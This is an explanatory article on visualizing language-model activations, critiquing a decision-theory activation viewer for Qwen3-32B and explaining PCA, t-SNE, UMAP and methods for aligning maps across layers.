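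The prompts describe decisions on which two theories often disagree. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that would do the most to cause one. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second box. EDT favours taking just the closed box, while CDT favours taking both, since your choice can't change what is already inside.

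Each of the 350 prompts has two prewritten answers, one in the style of each theory. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba stored at 4-bit precision, processes every prompt once with each answer, and the pipeline records the activation at the last token of the answer. This produces a table with 700 rows, two per prompt, and 5,120 columns at each of ten capture points: layers 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56 and 63, and the state after the final normalization.

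With prewritten answers, the map shows how the model represents two kinds of text, but not which answer the model would choose. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* also uses prewritten answers, with Qwen3-32B, to find a direction between short-term and long-term choices. It then adds the direction to the model's activations and reports large changes in the model's preferences. This kind of experiment can show that a direction affects behaviour, which a scatterplot can't.

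The viewer's prompts fall into three categories: versions of Newcomb's problem, problems with the same logical structure in a different setting (such as a medical decision), and controls on which EDT and CDT agree. In PCA mode, the axes often reflect the category or the format of the question, and the difference between EDT and CDT may be almost invisible. In contrast mode, the horizontal axis runs from the CDT average towards the EDT average, and the vertical axis typically reflects the scenario's content.

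Points also get fainter the farther they are from their group's average. The viewer calculates this distance in all 5,120 dimensions, so a faint point in the middle of a cluster represents an activation that is unusual in some way the map doesn't show.

The reported distances and probe results vary greatly between capture points:

| Capture point | Distance between group means | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
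| Layer 0 | 0.4 | Well above chance, with a large gap between validation and test |
| Layer 63 | 144.7 | 100% on validation prompts |
| After the final normalization | 9.1 | Remains high |

The validation figure of 100% from layer 40 onward comes from the project's companion page, *Layer Evolution Viewer*, which treats the contrast direction as the probe's direction. But according to *Activation Projection Explainer*, the probe is a logistic regression, which learns its own weights and generally ends up with a different direction. The perfect score may therefore be for a direction that the map doesn't display.

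The 100% is also hard to interpret because none of these three pages states whether prompts from the same scenario can appear in both the training and test sets. The 350 prompts come from 70 scenarios, an average of five each. If every scenario had exactly five prompts and the author had held out a random fifth of the pairs, more than 99% of the held-out prompts would share a scenario with a training prompt. The probe could then do well partly by recognising scenarios and their typical answers. Keeping each scenario entirely within one set would prevent this.

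### A difference already present at layer 0

The probe's success at layer 0 is suspicious because, before any processing, the activation depends only on the last token. *Activation Projection Explainer* treats the result as an artefact, explaining that the EDT and CDT answers often end in different tokens and that the probe has learned which endings go with which style.

This conclusion is right if layer 0 is the embedding. The document's two supporting signs are weaker. One is the small distance of 0.4 between the group means, but activations tend to grow with depth, so a genuine difference would also be expected to look small at layer 0. The other is the large gap between validation and test accuracy, which the document attributes to overfitting, but a probe normally trains on neither set. The gap could also arise if the validation prompts shared scenarios with the training prompts and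 the test prompts didn't, or if the sets were small.

The meaning of "layer 0" is also somewhat uncertain. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so a list that runs from 0 to 63 may refer to the states after the first and last layers. In that case, "layer 0" would already include one round of attention. Readers can check this on the map. Qwen3, like LLaMA, adds no position vector, so if "layer 0" were the embedding stage, all answers with the same last token would share a single dot.

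*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) shows how the choice of label affects this kind of result. Leung first trained probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed templates. The probes classified all 48 held-out prompts correctly from the embeddings alone. None of the test adjectives had appeared in training, but words with similar meanings already have similar embeddings.

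Leung then made the label depend on both the adjective and the presence of "not". "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative, so neither cue alone determined the label. Accuracy on 64 held-out prompts started at chance (50%) and reached 100% by layer 8. Only this second experiment shows the model combining information to make the label readable.

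The viewer's prompts could be redesigned in a similar way. A shared last token would remove the difference only at the embedding stage. A stronger design would use the same closing sentences for the EDT answer in some scenarios and the CDT answer in others. The two theories agree on the existing control cases, so if the two answers to those cases separate as widely as the Newcomb answers do, the horizontal axis probably reflects writing style more than decision theory.

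*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a post about the same project, leaves open whether models have an activation direction for this kind of reasoning and whether changing it would alter their choices.

### Why the three measures can disagree

The viewer shows three signs of a difference between groups: the distance between their means, the accuracy of the probe and the gap on the screen. These measure different things, so one can be large while another is small.

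The distance between means depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose an A prompt is at (100, 10) and a B prompt is at (100, −10), so they are 20 apart. If we scale both to unit length, they are about 0.2 apart, but a probe that checks the sign of the second number still separates them. The normalization in the viewer's final step similarly divides each activation by a measure of its own length, then multiplies each column by a learned weight. This can explain why the distance falls from 144.7 to 9.1 while the probe's accuracy stays high, so the drop is not a sign that the model is losing the distinction.

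The distance also doesn't account for how widely each group spreads. Suppose each group's values along the contrast direction follow a bell curve. If the means are 20 apart and the standard deviation is 50 in each group, a cutoff halfway between the means classifies only 58% of prompts correctly. If the means are 0.4 apart and the standard deviation is 0.05, a halfway cutoff classifies almost every prompt correctly. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives 0.4 in the first case and 8 in the second, so this ratio would be more useful to display than the distance alone.

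A probe can also succeed where the contrast direction fails. Consider three matched pairs of activations with two numbers each:

| Pair | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−3, −4) | (−5, −4) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Third | (5, 4) | (3, 4) |

The group means differ by (2, 0), so the contrast direction is (1, 0) and the horizontal coordinate is the first number. From left to right, the points alternate between B and A, so no cutoff separates the two groups. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives every A prompt a score of 1 and every B prompt a score of −1. This works because subtracting the second number cancels the variation that the pairs have in common.

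With only these two columns, the vertical axis of the contrast map would show the second number, and the groups would form two parallel diagonal lines. In a real table, the vertical axis may instead show a larger, unrelated source of variation, and the diagonal lines would disappear. Connecting the two members of each pair would still show the consistent difference within pairs, even though the groups overlap. In this example, every connecting line runs 2 units to the right from B to A.

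The gap on the screen also depends on how the axes are scaled. In the three-topic example, the contrast map is 2 units wide and 20 units tall. If both axes use the same scale, the groups form two narrow columns close together, but if the software stretches each axis to fill a square, the groups move to opposite edges. The scaling doesn't change the data or the probe's accuracy, so a viewer should print each axis's range and share of the variance.

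*Activation Projection Explainer* interprets complete overlap in PCA mode as a sign that the groups differ outside the plane, but they may not differ at all. It also treats a probe accuracy of about 50% as proof that no direction separates the groups. But with 5,120 columns and a few hundred training prompts, a probe may fail on new prompts because it had too few examples to find the right direction.

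## Nonlinear maps: t-SNE and UMAP

A linear map fails when the prompts form more groups than two directions can separate. t-SNE and UMAP instead find each prompt's neighbours in the full space, then move points on the screen until the neighbours there match as well as possible. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, treat these two steps as separate phases because a group missing from the first can't reappear in the second.

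### Neighbour probabilities in t-SNE

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It starts by asking how likely a prompt would be to pick each other prompt as its neighbour, if closer prompts had better odds. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, define the probability that prompt i picks prompt j as

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

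Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two activations, and the sum runs over every prompt except i. The top of the fraction is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on prompt i with width σᵢ.

Suppose there are only three other prompts, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the width is 1. The three Gaussian values are exp(−0.5) = 0.607, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4.5) = 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

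The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width that produces it at each prompt. Perplexity is 2 to the power of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. It works as a smooth count of neighbours. Three equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 3, and one neighbour with probability 1 gives 1.

| Width σ | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Perplexity |
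|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.806 | 0.180 | 0.015 | 1.72 |
| 1.16 | 0.725 | 0.238 | 0.037 | 2.01 |
| 2.00 | 0.487 | 0.334 | 0.179 | 2.79 |

So setting the perplexity to 2 gives a width of about 1.16 here. Typical perplexities for real data are between 5 and 50.

Each prompt has its own width, so only the relative distances to its neighbours affect their probabilities. Neighbours at distances 2, 4 and 6 would get the same probabilities as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3, because the width would also double. A tight group of prompts and a loose one can therefore look equally dense on the map.

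The probabilities p(j|i) and p(i|j) for a pair of prompts usually differ, so t-SNE combines them into one value, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of prompts. This also gives every outlier i some influence on the map, because its probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1 over all j, however far it is from the other prompts.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

On the map, t-SNE computes a similar value for each pair from rᵢⱼ, the distance between the two points on the screen:

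qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / (the sum of (1 + r²)⁻¹ over all pairs)

This curve is a Student t-distribution, the "t" in the method's name. It has heavy tails, so it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. Two points with a similarity of 0.01, before dividing by the sum, would be 2.1 apart under the Gaussian exp(−r²) but almost 10 apart under the Student curve.

The extra distance addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance apart, but in a plane only three can. A flat map therefore has too little room for all the points at moderate distances, and a Gaussian would crowd them together in the middle. The heavy tail lets them move outwards, which opens gaps between clusters. Because the heavy tail partly creates these gaps, their width is a poor guide to distances in the full space.

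t-SNE then looks for the arrangement with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of values:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The divergence generally gives a larger penalty for separating real neighbours than for creating false ones. With natural logarithms, a pair of neighbours that the map has separated, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, adds 0.023 to the total. If we swap the two values, the pair becomes a false neighbour pair and adds −0.002. It still does some harm because all the q values must add up to 1, which leaves less for real neighbours.

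The search begins with all points at random positions near the centre. At each step, every pair pulls together if its p is larger than its q and pushes apart if it is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps and multiplied the p values by 4 for the first 50. This "early exaggeration" draws neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can still move past one another.

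### UMAP's neighbour graph

UMAP is short for uniform manifold approximation and projection. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive it from topology, but the computation comes down to building a weighted graph and drawing it. The graph links each prompt to its k nearest neighbours, and the weight of the link from i to j is

w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k.

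For the prompt with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, ρ is 1 and the weights must add up to log₂ 3 = 1.585, whereas t-SNE's probabilities add up to 1. This requires a σ of about 1.13, which gives weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

If the same prompt were an outlier with neighbours at distances 101, 102 and 103, subtracting ρ would still leave 0, 1 and 2, so the weights would be the same. UMAP therefore connects an isolated prompt to its neighbours as strongly as it connects a prompt in the middle of a cluster to its own.

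The link from j to i often has a different weight, so UMAP combines the two:

vᵢⱼ = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) × w(j→i)

If we read the weights as independent probabilities, this is the chance that at least one of the two links exists. Weights of 0.41 and 0.5 combine to 0.71. Weights of 1 and 0 combine to 1, so an outlier keeps a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour even if k other prompts are closer to that neighbour.

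Van der Hoorn and colleagues check this graph before drawing anything. For each prompt, they measure precision as the share of link weight that goes to prompts with the same label. If a prompt's three links had combined weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and only the third neighbour had a different label, precision would be 0.89. Recall measures how many of the prompts with the same label are linked to that prompt at all. Low precision throughout the graph means that the labels don't match the neighbourhoods, and changing the layout won't fix that. If precision is high but no cluster is visible, the layout is the most likely cause, although low recall can also leave a group in scattered pieces.

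### From the graph to the map

UMAP gives two points at distance r on the map a similarity of s = 1 / (1 + a·r²ᵇ). It chooses a and b to fit a target curve that stays at 1 up to the distance `min_dist` and falls off exponentially after that. Setting both a and b to 1 gives t-SNE's curve.

The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy between the weights and the similarities:

C = Σ [v log(v / s) + (1 − v) log((1 − v) / (1 − s))]

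The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. In theory, the loss penalizes both kinds of error equally. A pair with v = 0.9 and s = 0.1 has a loss of 1.76, as does a pair with v = 0.1 and s = 0.9.

In practice, UMAP approximates the second part by sampling instead of computing it for every pair. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it pushes one of them away from a few randomly drawn points, which it assumes are unlinked to it. With 100,000 points, this assumption is nearly always correct, but with 350 prompts and 15 neighbours each, about 4% of the draws are neighbours of the prompt being pushed. McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 samples, partly because of this sampling and partly because the search for neighbours is approximate.

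### What the user chooses

The Python library umap-learn is the original implementation of UMAP. These are its main settings, with the defaults given in umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*:

| Setting | Default | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| `n_neighbors` | 15 | Low values give many small islands, high values a broad layout with less detail |
| `min_dist` | 0.1 | Low values give tight clumps, high values an even spread |
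| `metric` | Euclidean distance | Decides which prompts count as neighbours |
| `init` | Spectral | Sets the starting positions, which can affect how groups lie relative to one another |
| `random_state` | None | A fixed number makes the run repeatable |

In t-SNE, perplexity does the job of `n_neighbors`, and there is no equivalent of `min_dist`.

umap-learn's *Basic UMAP Parameters* shows the effect of these settings on 800 random points, spread evenly through a four-dimensional cube. With 2 neighbours, the map breaks up into short chains and single points. With 20 it gives a fairly good overall view, and with 200 it shows the broad arrangement but no longer keeps the most similar points together. The data contain no real groups, so all the islands at low settings come from chance clumps in the sample. McInnes and colleagues compare this to people seeing constellations among the stars,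 and warn that it happens most with small, noisy samples.

`min_dist` matters less, and McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic. Small clumps and strings stand out when it is 0, while values near 1 spread the points more evenly, which makes individual points easier to hover over.

The metric can change the shape of the whole map. In the same demonstration, each point also stands for a colour. Comparing only the amount of red arranges the points along a line, while comparing only hue arranges them in a ring. For prompts, the usual choice is between Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors, so very long activations, which can dominate PCA, don't dominate a UMAP map that uses it.

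The spectral start computes rough positions from the neighbour graph. Users can also start from PCA coordinates, random positions or their own array. The later steps still involve chance, so the map varies between runs unless the user fixes `random_state`. Fixing the seed makes the map reproducible, but that map may not be typical of the ones other seeds would produce.

UMAP's `fit` method accepts labels as an optional second argument and uses them when placing the points. A gap between labelled groups is much weaker evidence on such a map than on one made without labels. If there are more identical rows than `n_neighbors`, copies of the same activation can also land in different regions. LLaMA prompts that all end in a full stop would produce such duplicates if someone mapped their last tokens before the first layer. PCA would show them as a single dot, but UMAP could scatter hundreds of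 them across the map. Setting `unique` to true merges the duplicates first.

### Compared with PCA

| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One matrix decomposition | Standard version grows with the square of the number of prompts | Grows slightly faster than the number of prompts |
| Repeatability | Same map apart from flipped axes, if any approximate SVD has a fixed seed | Depends on the random start | Varies between runs without a fixed seed |
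| New prompts | Fixed formula | No formula in the standard version | `transform` places them among the existing points |
| Axes | Distance along a known direction | No meaning | No meaning |

Running time is rarely a reason to choose between t-SNE and UMAP for a few hundred prompts. McInnes and colleagues timed both on a laptop, using 1,440 images with 16,384 values each. UMAP took 12 seconds and a fast version of t-SNE took 22. The difference only becomes serious for large collections. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, UMAP took 87 seconds and t-SNE took 1,450.

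To test repeatability, McInnes and colleagues also compared maps of random subsamples with a map of the full dataset, a million blood-cell measurements. After they rotated and rescaled the maps to match, UMAP's points moved less with a 5% subsample than t-SNE's did at any sample size. The methods' usual starting positions may explain part of this gap, since t-SNE as first published starts at random and UMAP starts from the graph. The result is also weak evidence about tables of 350 rows, where a 5% subsample would be 17 prompts.

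Adding a new prompt is harder than with PCA. Van der Maaten and Hinton designed t-SNE to show the structure in a given dataset, and the basic method has to run again whenever the data change. umap-learn's `transform` finds the new prompt's nearest neighbours among the old ones and uses them to position it. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) covers parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to compute the coordinates, and progressive UMAP, which handles data that arrive in a stream.

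Every variant places a new prompt among the old ones, even if it resembles none of them. To help users spot such cases, a viewer can show the full-space distance from each new prompt to its nearest neighbour, next to the typical distance among the original prompts.

The axes have no meaning because both methods work only with the distances between points on the map. Rotating or mirroring the finished map leaves every distance, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Labels such as "UMAP 1" give the reader no information, so it is better to omit them.

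### Attention and feed-forward outputs in LLaMA

The study by Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo used UMAP to map the outputs of attention and feed-forward (MLP) parts before the model adds them to the residual stream. Each point represented one output at one token. The vectors came from the middle blocks, 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA-7B. Before the UMAP step, PCA reduced LLaMA's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512.

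The 5.8 million vectors from LLaMA alone were too many for UMAP to process together. Ning and colleagues therefore fitted each map to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors, then used `transform` to place and display a different random set of 500,000. They chose cosine distance because of the hypothesis that models represent properties as directions.

The separate regions for attention and feed-forward outputs appeared in the UMAP maps of both models. PCA showed the same split, with and without scaling the vectors to unit length, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP. The PCA maps showed averages over many passages, which hides variation between texts, while the UMAP maps showed individual vectors, so each method partly compensates for the other's weaknesses. Training a probe on the full vectors would be a further check and would measure the separation.

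### Outliers that squeezed the map

A peer reviewer questioned how stable the UMAP maps were, so Ning and colleagues repeated the runs. The GPT-2 maps showed the same patterns each time. The LLaMA maps also showed the split every time, but in some runs a few distant points took up most of the plot and compressed everything else. Of six example runs, three had no such outliers, two had a moderately compressed main cloud, and one had a main cloud compressed into a small area.

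Very long vectors couldn't be the cause, because cosine distance ignores length. The vectors also weren't close enough to zero to have nearly random directions, since the shortest had length 0.87 and the median length was 5.73. Displaying the same vectors used for fitting made no noticeable difference, and a full day of tuning didn't remove the problem.

Fitting to more data made the outliers worse. Many maps fitted to 100,000 vectors had none, while nearly all those fitted to 500,000 had extreme ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that a small number of vectors may cause the outliers whenever they are in the fitting sample. They doubt that there are hundreds of such vectors, since a sample of 100,000 would almost never miss them all. A few dozen would fit both observations. If any one of 33 vectors were enough, about 95% of the larger samples and 44% of the smaller ones would contain at least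 one.

For one map, Ning and colleagues searched the first 15 of the 64 passages by hand and found outliers in two. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors. It was the feed-forward output of block 20 at a full stop in some recipes. The other passage had 137 outliers, all from the attention part of block 19. Of these, 134 were at vertical bars, although other vertical bars in the passage had no outliers.

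These two sets contain the false neighbours described earlier, which nearly overlapped on the map despite a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. UMAP's local scaling may explain this. Each vector's nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1 even if it is far away, so two vectors that resemble almost nothing can land in the same part of the map. *UMAP API Guide* describes a related problem in which umap-learn treats points that are maximally different from the rest of the data as perfectly similar to a random set of others. The `disconnection_distance` setting can prevent this by cutting links above a chosen length, and would be worth trying on data like these.

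### With a few hundred prompts

A nonlinear map is most useful when the prompts may form many small groups. Ten groups that are all equally far apart span nine dimensions. If the groups are the same size, the first two principal components capture only two ninths of the between-group variance, so some groups will probably overlap on a PCA map. t-SNE or UMAP can show each group as a separate cluster.

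Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 400 photographs, ten each of 40 people, a dataset about the size of a typical prompt collection. They used PCA to reduce each photograph from 10,304 pixels to 30 numbers, then ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 40. It separated the people much better than the other methods they tried. Some people's photographs formed two clusters, usually because of differences in head direction, expression or glasses. Prompts on one topic could split in the same way if they followed two templates.

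The decision theory prompts in the *Activation Space Viewer* would be good to map with UMAP. Each scenario has ten answers on average, so a map with about ten neighbours could show whether the activations group by scenario. If they do, that would strengthen the suspicion that the probe was recognising scenarios.

PCA and a contrast direction are better starting points for studying a single difference between two groups, because researchers can check and reuse their axes. They are also better for curves and gradual progressions. Ning and colleagues switched back to PCA to study the effect of token position, because UMAP doesn't meaningfully preserve geometric shapes.

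With so few prompts, it takes little time to try 5, 15 and 50 neighbours with several seeds each, and to inspect the full-space neighbours of any group that keeps appearing. A group that appears only with 5 neighbours may be due to chance. The user can also compute the full-space neighbours exactly and pass them to umap-learn as `precomputed_knn`, which avoids the approximate search but prevents adding new prompts later.

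## Comparing the same prompts across layers

Fitting a new map at each layer is the simplest way to follow prompts through a model, but the apparent movement of points between maps can be misleading because each fit has its own axes.

Suppose four prompts cover every combination of two topic values, 3 and −3, and two tone values, 1 and −1. Topic has the larger variance, so PCA makes it the horizontal axis and tone the vertical axis. Ten layers later, the topic values are unchanged but the tone values have grown to 5 and −5, so the axes swap. The prompt with topic 3 and negative tone moves from (3, −1) to (−5, 3) on the map, a distance of 8.9, although it has moved only 4 in the full space.

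Even if the axes keep their meaning, PCA can flip one of them, or rotate both if their variances are similar. t-SNE and UMAP can also move whole clusters.

Activations from different layers share a coordinate system, even though their maps don't. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so subtracting a prompt's activation after layer 10 from its activation after layer 20 gives exactly what layers 11 through 20 added.

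### What separate maps can still show

Separate maps are fine for questions about one layer at a time, such as whether two groups overlap there. *StateSwap* (2026) fitted a three-component PCA at each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B to compare two framings of multiple-choice questions. The framings overlapped in early layers, separated in intermediate ones and moved closer together in late ones. A separate measure of separability rose and fell in the same way, so this conclusion doesn't depend on matching positions between maps.

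*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected concepts at one of ten positions in a prompt and mapped the activation of the final prompt token. In all three model families, the points mostly overlapped at one layer and formed ten separate clusters, one per position, at the next. The study also used K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a set number of groups without seeing the labels. K-means accuracy was already above chance one layer before the clusters appeared, though far lower than at the next layer. The maps did not show this weaker pattern.

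If the question is how individual prompts move, the maps need a shared frame. There are four common ways to get one.

### One PCA for all layers

The first is to put the activations from every layer into one table and run PCA on it. All layers then share the same average and axes, so a point that moves on the map has also moved in the full space. But differences between layers can account for most of the spread on the map, especially because activation vectors tend to get longer with depth.

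Here are two prompts, A and B, at three layers:

| Layer | A | B | A at unit length | B at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (0.995, 0.100) | (0.995, −0.100) |
| Second | (20, 2) | (20, −2) | (0.995, 0.100) | (0.995, −0.100) |
| Third | (40, 4) | (40, −4) | (0.995, 0.100) | (0.995, −0.100) |

In a joint PCA of the original vectors, the horizontal axis accounts for 95.7% of the variance, and both prompts move far to the right across the layers. This movement comes only from the vectors growing longer, though it looks like a major change in how the model represents the prompts. At unit length, each prompt stays at the same point at all three layers, and the only remaining variation is the difference between A and B.

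In the ICLR Blogposts maps of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, activations scaled to unit length still showed a clear progression from layer to layer, so activations change in both direction and length with depth. However, each point was an average over passages or tokens, so the smooth paths don't show that individual tokens move smoothly.

If the map maker isn't interested in the progression across layers, they can subtract each layer's average before the joint fit. This leaves more room on the map for differences between prompts, but it hides any movement that all the prompts share.

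A joint fit can also miss a difference that exists at only one layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers with equal variance, and the difference accounts for half the variance at one of them. The difference then makes up 1.6% of the total variance, so it probably won't show up in the first two components.

### Using the axes of one layer everywhere

The second option is to fit the axes at one layer and project every other layer's activations onto them. This works for both PCA and a contrast direction. Each axis keeps the same meaning across layers, and the chosen layer looks the same as it would on its own map.

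The model may represent the same property along different directions at different layers. Suppose two groups lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at layer 20, but at (0, 1) and (0, −1) at layer 10. The first coordinate separates them at layer 20 but is 0 for both at layer 10, so a viewer who sees only that coordinate may wrongly conclude that the difference hasn't appeared by layer 10.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows how much transfer between layers can vary by model. A probe trained to read numbers from one layer's activations was tested on all the other layers. Transfer was weakest in Olmo 2 1B. The Llama models showed a strong divide between the input and output embeddings and the layers in between. Axes from a middle layer may therefore work for its neighbours but not for the input or output embeddings.

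A useful check is to print the share of each layer's variance that the borrowed axes capture. If that share falls from 60% to 5%, the points may bunch up in the middle because the map no longer shows what distinguishes them. It also helps to repeat the map with axes from another layer, since the axes favor the layer they were fitted to.

### Procrustes alignment

The third option keeps the separate maps but turns or mirrors one of them to match the other as closely as possible. This is called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let A and B be the two maps, each stored as a table with one row per prompt and two columns, with the prompts in the same order. After centring both tables, we look for the rotation or reflection R that makes the total squared distance between the rows of A and BR as small as possible. The solution again comes from a singular value decomposition:

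BᵀA = USVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ

In this example, the second map is the first one turned 90 degrees anticlockwise:

| Prompt | Earlier layer (A) | Later layer (B) | Apparent movement | Later layer after alignment (BR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2.83 | (2, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.41 | (0, 1) |
| Third | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | 2.83 | (−2, 0) |
| Fourth | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 1.41 | (0, −1) |

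Every prompt seems to have moved. BᵀA has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its singular values are 8 and 2. The resulting R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It turns the later map 90 degrees clockwise, which removes all the apparent movement.

Alignment can also spread one prompt's movement over the others. Suppose the first prompt had really moved outwards by 2, to (0, 4) on the later map. Centring would then shift the whole map by 0.5, so after alignment the first prompt would appear to have moved by 1.5 and each of the others by 0.5 in the opposite direction. With hundreds of prompts, this effect is small if only one moves, but not if a large group does.

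Rotations and reflections don't change the distances within a map, so this is a fairly safe correction. Some versions of Procrustes also rescale one map to match the other, which hides any overall growth or shrinkage. No version can recover what the projection has left out. If one map shows topic and tone while the other shows topic and length, R will line up the topics as closely as possible, but the remaining movement will come from comparing tone with length. A large distance after alignment is a warning that this may have happened.

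### Aligned UMAP

With UMAP, rotating the maps is often not enough, because clusters can also change places. umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP* suggests two remedies besides Procrustes. One is to start each map from the point positions on the previous map. The other, which generally aligns the maps better, is to compute all the maps together with a penalty on differences in a shared point's position between maps, as the `AlignedUMAP` class does.

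It takes a list of tables, one per layer, and a list of `relations` that link the rows of each table to those of the next. If every table lists the prompts in the same order, row 0 links to row 0, row 1 to row 1, and so on. `alignment_window_size` sets how many maps forwards and backwards the algorithm uses when aligning them, and `alignment_regularisation` sets how strongly it keeps the points in place. A high regularisation value gives steadier maps but lowers the quality of each one.

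Smooth movement on these maps is weak evidence of gradual change in the model, because strong alignment can make an abrupt change in the activations, say at layer 12, look spread over several layers. One can test for this by rerunning the maps with a much lower `alignment_regularisation` and by comparing the prompts' nearest neighbours in the full activation space just before and after that layer.

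`AlignedUMAP` also has an `update` method for adding maps later. It aligns each new map only with earlier ones, so according to the umap-learn documentation, the results are worse than when all the maps are fitted together. The method is meant for data that arrive over time. There is little reason to use it for layers, which are all available after one run of the model.

### LayerFlow

Sevastjanova and colleagues built LayerFlow so users can follow points from layer to layer and see how much to trust each map. The examples use BERT and English sentences from the Groningen Meaning Bank. A user picks a word such as "strike", and each point is the activation of that word in one sentence, not of a whole prompt.

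The screen shows one scatterplot per layer, side by side, with lines connecting the same word across layers. The user can choose PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP, and can compare two methods in parallel rows. Selecting points in one plot highlights them in all the others, and hovering over a point shows its sentence.

Separate lines quickly become hard to read, so the tool merges them into flows. Words that stay together from one layer to the next form a wide band, and a word that changes cluster stands out as a thin strand. If two clusters are at the same height, the tool moves one up so that their bands don't overlap. This makes the flows easier to follow but distorts the distances between clusters, so a cluster's height isn't always its original coordinate.

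The tool offers several ways to compare the map with the full space:

- **Cluster outlines** enclose the points that form a cluster in the full space. If an outline matches a visible group on the map, the group is more likely to be real. A single outlier can stretch an outline across much of the plot.
- **Distance matrices** show the distance between every pair of words as a coloured grid. Blocks in the grid can reveal groups that the map has merged.
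- **Nearest-neighbour lines** connect each word to its closest neighbours in the full space. A long line means that the map has separated the pair.
- **Cluster labels** name the most common property of a group, such as a part of speech or a phrase, with a bar for how well the label fits.

The clusters depend on the distance measure and the clustering method. Sevastjanova and colleagues use cosine distance both in the full space and on the map. Cosine distance is questionable on the map because it depends on where the origin is, and the origin of a UMAP map has no meaning. The tool also picks the best-scoring clustering method separately for each layer, so the number of clusters can change between layers partly because the method has changed.

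### The two error rates

Sevastjanova and colleagues also introduce a false positive rate and a false negative rate, which the tool calculates for each word. They wanted to avoid the fixed number of neighbours that common neighbourhood scores like trustworthiness often use.

Suppose a word belongs to a cluster of five words in the full space. The tool joins all the points on the map into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them, and collects the four points nearest to the word along the tree. The false positive rate is the share of all words outside the cluster that it collects, and the false negative rate is the share of the other four words in the cluster that it misses.

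The tool always collects as many points as the word has companions, so every outsider it collects means one companion missed. The two rates differ only in what they divide by, and cluster size therefore has a big effect on them. These are the worst possible results on a map of 150 words:

| Size of the word's full-space cluster | Companions missed | Outsiders collected | False negative rate | False positive rate |
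|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 145 | 100% | 2.8% |
| 145 | 5 of 144 | 5 of 5 | 3.5% | 100% |

A map can thus have a low false positive rate even if it has separated a word from its entire cluster, while a high rate may mean only that the map has misplaced a few outliers.

### "Strike", "cell" and "post"

A computational linguist used the tool to explore three words. For "strike", the linguist compared PCA and Aligned UMAP at two middle layers. On the PCA maps, many nearest-neighbour lines ran between separate clusters, and some lines within clusters were long. Aligned UMAP showed three distinct clusters that mostly matched groups in the full space, including one for hunger strikes. Words also changed cluster between layers more often on the PCA maps, but this is weak evidence against PCA because Aligned UMAP is designed to limit such movement.

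For "cell", Aligned UMAP separated mobile phones from the other meanings in the first layers. Prison cells, biological cells and political cells lay close together, and the clustering algorithm merged them into one group. This clustering error lowered the quality scores, even though the linguist could see that the three meanings occupied separate areas of the map.

PCA also separated the phones, along its first axis. The second axis separated biological cells from prison cells in layers 2, 4 and 5. The paper doesn't mention layer 3, where the second axis may have represented something else, as in the example of topic and tone. In layers 4 and 5, prison-cell sentences containing the phrase "cell block" formed another group, so the map was partly sorting sentences by wording. False positive rates were low for most clusters. After looking at other measures too, the linguist judged both methods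 fairly trustworthy.

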